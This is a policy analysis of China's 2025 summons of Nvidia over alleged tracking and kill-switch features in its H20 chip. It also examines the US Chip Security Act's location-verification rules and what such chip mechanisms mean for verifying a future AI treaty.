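China's internet regulator has already confronted Nvidia over tracking and shutdown features, though no treaty is close. The dispute concerned the H20, a chip slower than Nvidia's best processors, which the company designed to stay within US export limits. It began with proposals in the US Congress, none of which had become law.

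### From a proposal in Congress to a summons in Beijing

Reuters reported in May 2025 that Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, was preparing a bill that would require regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for stopping chips without a valid export license from booting up. Foster said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

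On May 15, eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would require location checks but not a boot lock.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia on July 31, about two weeks after the company announced that the US government would let it resume H20 sales. To justify the summons, the regulator said in a public notice that serious security problems had been exposed in Nvidia's AI chips, that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. Citing China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, the CAC told Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20 and submit supporting documents.

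Of these grounds, only the one about the lawmakers is easy to confirm. The notice named no experts and described no flaw, and the CAC published no test results with it. The regulator may have been referring to the Reuters interviews, but the experts there were agreeing with Foster about tracking, which is a much smaller claim than saying that a shutdown function works.

Even if the technology is mature, the H20 doesn't necessarily contain it. Petrie argued in 2024 that a firmware update could add license checks to chips like the H100. Beijing therefore had reason to think that an update could add an off-switch to the H20, but it hasn't shown that the chip had one.

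Nvidia denied having any backdoor that would let someone access or control its chips remotely. In August it published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, aimed at Washington as much as Beijing. Nvidia wrote that its GPUs do not have kill switches and should not have them, because attackers would exploit them and customers would lose trust in American technology. It noted that its GPUs are inside medical scanners and air traffic radar systems.

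The statement is still only a denial. It lists "independent validation" as part of good security, but doesn't offer Chinese experts the H20's firmware or design files to examine. Even with those files, the experts could not have confirmed the denial, because nobody can fully check a finished leading-edge chip.

That same month, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might end up in China. This shows that the US government was willing to track such hardware without telling the buyer, but the trackers were separate devices in the packaging or the servers, so they don't support the claim about the H20.

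### What China did about purchases

Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, according to the Financial Times, the CAC told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia made for China.

The United States then changed its policy in December 2025, when President Trump decided to allow sales of the faster H200 to China. Licensing in January made those sales possible again, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). But an American export official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China as of February 24, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). *Nvidia Demands Full Upfront Payment for H200 AI Chips in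 China*, a brief item on a site for investors, reports that Beijing had instructed companies to halt their H200 orders, which may be one reason.

These decisions are weak evidence of how much the Chinese government feared a backdoor. It also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security warning about an American competitor helps with that. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in its latest quarter, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). A government convinced that Nvidia's products were generally unsafe would probably have stopped those sales too.

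The CAC could make its accusation without finding a suspicious circuit, because American politicians had publicly asked for one of the two features it named. For a treaty negotiator, this matters more than the CAC's motive.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft dated July 15, 2025, covers advanced chips and the computers that contain them. It would let the Secretary of Commerce limit the rules to products marketed for AI data centers. Before anyone exports such a product, or moves it within or between foreign countries, it would need protection from a "chip security mechanism". The draft gives these examples:

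- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic certificates from a company with its headquarters in the United States, or from its subsidiary, that all the chips are accounted for, if the company keeps secure control of them
- location checks by ping from a trusted landmark server
- any other method that the Secretary finds can establish a chip's location with significant confidence

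An owner could therefore satisfy the law without installing anything on the chip, if the Secretary accepted audits.

Under the July draft, a company with an export license must promptly tell the Commerce Department if it gets credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to the wrong user or shows signs of tampering. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), instead requires a report whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. Owners get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism first. After that, a chip's failure to respond would require a report even without evidence of smuggling.

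The main deadlines became longer between the two versions that Rehman compares:

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Require mechanisms for exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Set up reports of diversion and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Finish a study of better mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
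| Require those mechanisms | Mandatory if judged appropriate, within 2 years of the study | Optional, within 2 years of the study |

If the Act became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027, and the better ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman suspects pressure from the chip industry caused the delays. She also points out that the audits are only "periodic", which could give a cheating owner time to move chips before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspectors make surprise visits to prevent this.

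Foreign governments have the most reason to look closely at the study of better mechanisms. An earlier list of topics for the study included ways to verify workloads and to modify the functions of illegally acquired chips, which could mean shutting them down. The July draft appears to delete both, but it keeps a general category for any other method that might prevent diversion and lets the Secretary consider any national security or foreign policy objective. It also requires an analysis of whether a new mechanism would introduce vulnerabilities.

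Under the same draft, nothing in the Act is to be read as *directing* the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (restricting where a chip will work). The clause also covers location checks built into the hardware and mechanisms that undermine a chip's cybersecurity. This is a real concession to the critics, but it doesn't ban any of these mechanisms. A later government could still look for the power to require a kill switch in another law, so a state that bought American chips under this clause would have no promise that they would stay free of one.

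### From a 42–0 vote to the defense bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act 42–0 in March 2026. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three chip bills to the package. Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the plan needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed. As of December 4, the Act was close to passing but not yet law. Congressional leaders had not released the final text, so its wording could still differ from the committee's version.

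Scott gave his approval shortly before a hearing at which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang said the company had complied with export controls. He had earlier claimed there was no evidence of diversion, according to the CAIS Action Fund. His admission removes the argument that the Act addresses a problem that doesn't exist.

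China is likely to see the location checks as part of a plan to keep it from getting advanced chips at all, because of the other two bills in the package. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips.

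### Whether tracking is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Act, replies that working prototypes already exist on H100 chips and that Nvidia itself has called software-based checks "technically feasible to develop". It also complains that the trade associations want the technology validated at global scale before the law takes effect but oppose the deployment that would validate it.

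In November 2026, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had been more willing in private than in public to say the company could meet the technical requirements. He said they never put anything in writing, but their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, and his recollection of an undocumented conversation would be weak evidence by itself.

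On November 30, Nvidia announced that foreign cloud companies must run its Fleet Intelligence software, which makes his account easier to believe. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, according to 快科技's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Nvidia gave no starting date and did not make clear whether the requirement covers older chips.

The association's objection is therefore weak if it means that location checks can't work at all. It is stronger as a warning about cost and errors across millions of chips, especially when some owners are trying to cheat. A check that works for 100,000 chips with cooperative owners may work badly on a few thousand that smugglers have moved and disguised. But the Act also accepts audits and inventories, so its success doesn't depend on pings alone.

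### The Clipper chip comparison

Nvidia's August 2025 statement uses the Clipper chip as its main historical example. The US government introduced this encryption chip in 1993 to protect telephone calls while keeping a way to listen in. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. The chip sent a block of data with every call, and officials with both halves could use it to recover the key to the conversation.

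NVIDIA argues that the scheme created central points an enemy could attack, that researchers found basic flaws in it, and that users lost confidence simply because the government had access. All three objections apply to some proposed chip controls, though not equally.

The Clipper chip's best-known flaw helped users escape the government's control. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that only a 16-bit check protected the block of data that officials needed to decode a call. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average, and then make an encrypted call that officials couldn't decode. The equivalent for AI chips is an owner faking a location reply, which should worry the inspecting state more than the inspected one.

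A better example of attackers misusing an existing control comes from Greece. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders took over the lawful surveillance functions in Vodafone Greece's telephone switches and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. They didn't need to invent their own wiretapping functions, which supports Nvidia's warning that attackers will look for any built-in control.

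But Nvidia's comparison is much more convincing against off-switches than against location checks, because attackers who capture a shutdown command can stop chips. If they capture a landmark server that only sends pings, they learn roughly where chips are. That is harmful to a military site, but it doesn't let them copy weights or turn anything off.

Designers can also avoid the single point of failure that Nvidia objects to. A license that requires three of five signatures is harder to compromise than the Clipper keys were, and an audit adds no secret access to the chip. Nvidia's existing products already have a single point of failure, the company's firmware signing key, and refusing to add new controls does not remove it.

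Nvidia's best argument is that these features damage confidence, and the H20 dispute supports it. Nvidia had to defend the H20 over a feature that nobody had shown it contained, whereas the Clipper chip did have a backdoor when people lost trust in it.

### Whether a location check is a backdoor

"Backdoor" usually means a hidden way to get into or control a system. A location check that the buyer knows about, and that only answers pings, doesn't fit that description. The Chinese outlet 快科技 makes a similar distinction about Nvidia's new rule, warning readers not to mistake Fleet Intelligence for a built-in GPS tracker or a remote shutdown system.

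The CAC put tracking and shutdown together in one notice, although they do different kinds of harm. American lawmakers have also combined the two. Foster's original plan included both tracking and a boot lock, and he now intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced GPUs. Someone would have to verify that license before a chip could connect. The Chip Security Act doesn't require a kill switch, but a later law could.

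Consent is also harder to judge than the definition suggests. In 2025 NVIDIA defended location features on phones as "optional software features, controlled by the user". Some foreign customers now have to run Fleet Intelligence, so it no longer clearly fits that description, although this doesn't make it a backdoor.

The CAIS Action Fund argues that adding location data would require little technical change because chips already transmit extensive data about temperature and power use. This may reassure an American company worried about costs, but a Chinese defense ministry could conclude that someone might redirect the data its chips already produce.

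How much the law would disclose also depends on how the Secretary of Commerce uses it. One question under the March 2026 text is whether a chip has gone to a "destination of concern", which a mechanism could answer with a yes or a no, disclosing very little. But the text also lets the department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, which would give the US government a map of other countries' computing power, including that of American allies.

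### What export control does to a treaty's chances

Rehman wants that record to be mandatory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty. Export controls can also fund equipment that treaty planners need. If thousands of companies run location checks for several years, engineers will learn how often the checks fail and which tricks smugglers use, and treaty negotiators can use those findings instead of laboratory tests.

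The record would be of limited use for checking China. It would cover chips that left the United States legally, and most of those would go to other countries if the Overwatch Act passes. It would omit Chinese-made chips and show smuggled chips only as missing. China would also have little reason to accept an American list of its chips as neutral evidence.

The H20 dispute shows that tracking and shutdown features create political distrust. They have been publicly proposed as tools for catching chips on their way to China. If the same engineers propose them for a treaty, a Chinese negotiator will reasonably suspect that the treaty is export control under another name. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reacted when the features were only proposals, so waiting to see what the final law does may not prevent this suspicion.

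It is uncertain how much harm this has done, because China's wish for its own chip industry could have produced much of the same behavior. The harm also comes mainly from American control, not from using signal timing to locate chips. Chinese officials who refuse pings from servers that report to the US Commerce Department might accept them from landmark servers run jointly by both states. Chips that sign their reports for a joint body would also be easier to defend than ones that sign for Nvidia.

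The fewer American chips China buys, the less inspectors can verify about China through features in Nvidia's hardware. A treaty would then require Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers to build matching features, which American inspectors would distrust for the same reasons that China distrusts Nvidia's. That makes separate devices, such as jointly built network taps, more attractive than they were when both countries were expected to use Nvidia chips.

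### What each side could accept

The public positions leave some room for agreement, mainly on checks that don't give anyone control over the chip.

| Party | Opposes | Has accepted or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| The CAC | Backdoors, including tracking and remote shutdown | Asked Nvidia for an explanation and proof, without saying what proof would be enough |
| Nvidia | Kill switches and hidden access in hardware | Monitoring software, now compulsory for some foreign customers, and site inspections |
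| Semiconductor Industry Association | Tracking mandates that it considers untested | According to the CAIS Action Fund, trade associations want validation at global scale first |
| Supporters of the Chip Security Act | Unchecked exports | Audits, company certificates or pings, with no required kill switch |
| Foster | Advanced chips operating without permission | Location checks now, operating licenses in a later bill |

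Nvidia has left limits on chip sales to politicians. In its November announcement, quoted in IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the company said it was confident that Congress and the administration would decide which chips may go to countries of concern and in what quantities. Nvidia can accept government limits on sales, but a control built into its chips threatens its reputation with every customer.

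Some Chinese scientists have been more open to verification than the CAC's notice suggests. In September 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University, and Western researchers signed a statement at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice. The statement called for privacy-preserving ways for states to check one another's claims about AI safety, and for international teams to develop and stress-test these methods together. It listed mechanisms on AI chips as one possible method, alongside independent audits and software records.

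Under the signatories' conditions, Chinese engineers would help design the mechanism and try to break it, and it would apply to American data centers too. These conditions are close to what the CAC's complaint implies, although the signatories were not speaking for the Chinese government and signed ten months before the H20 summons.
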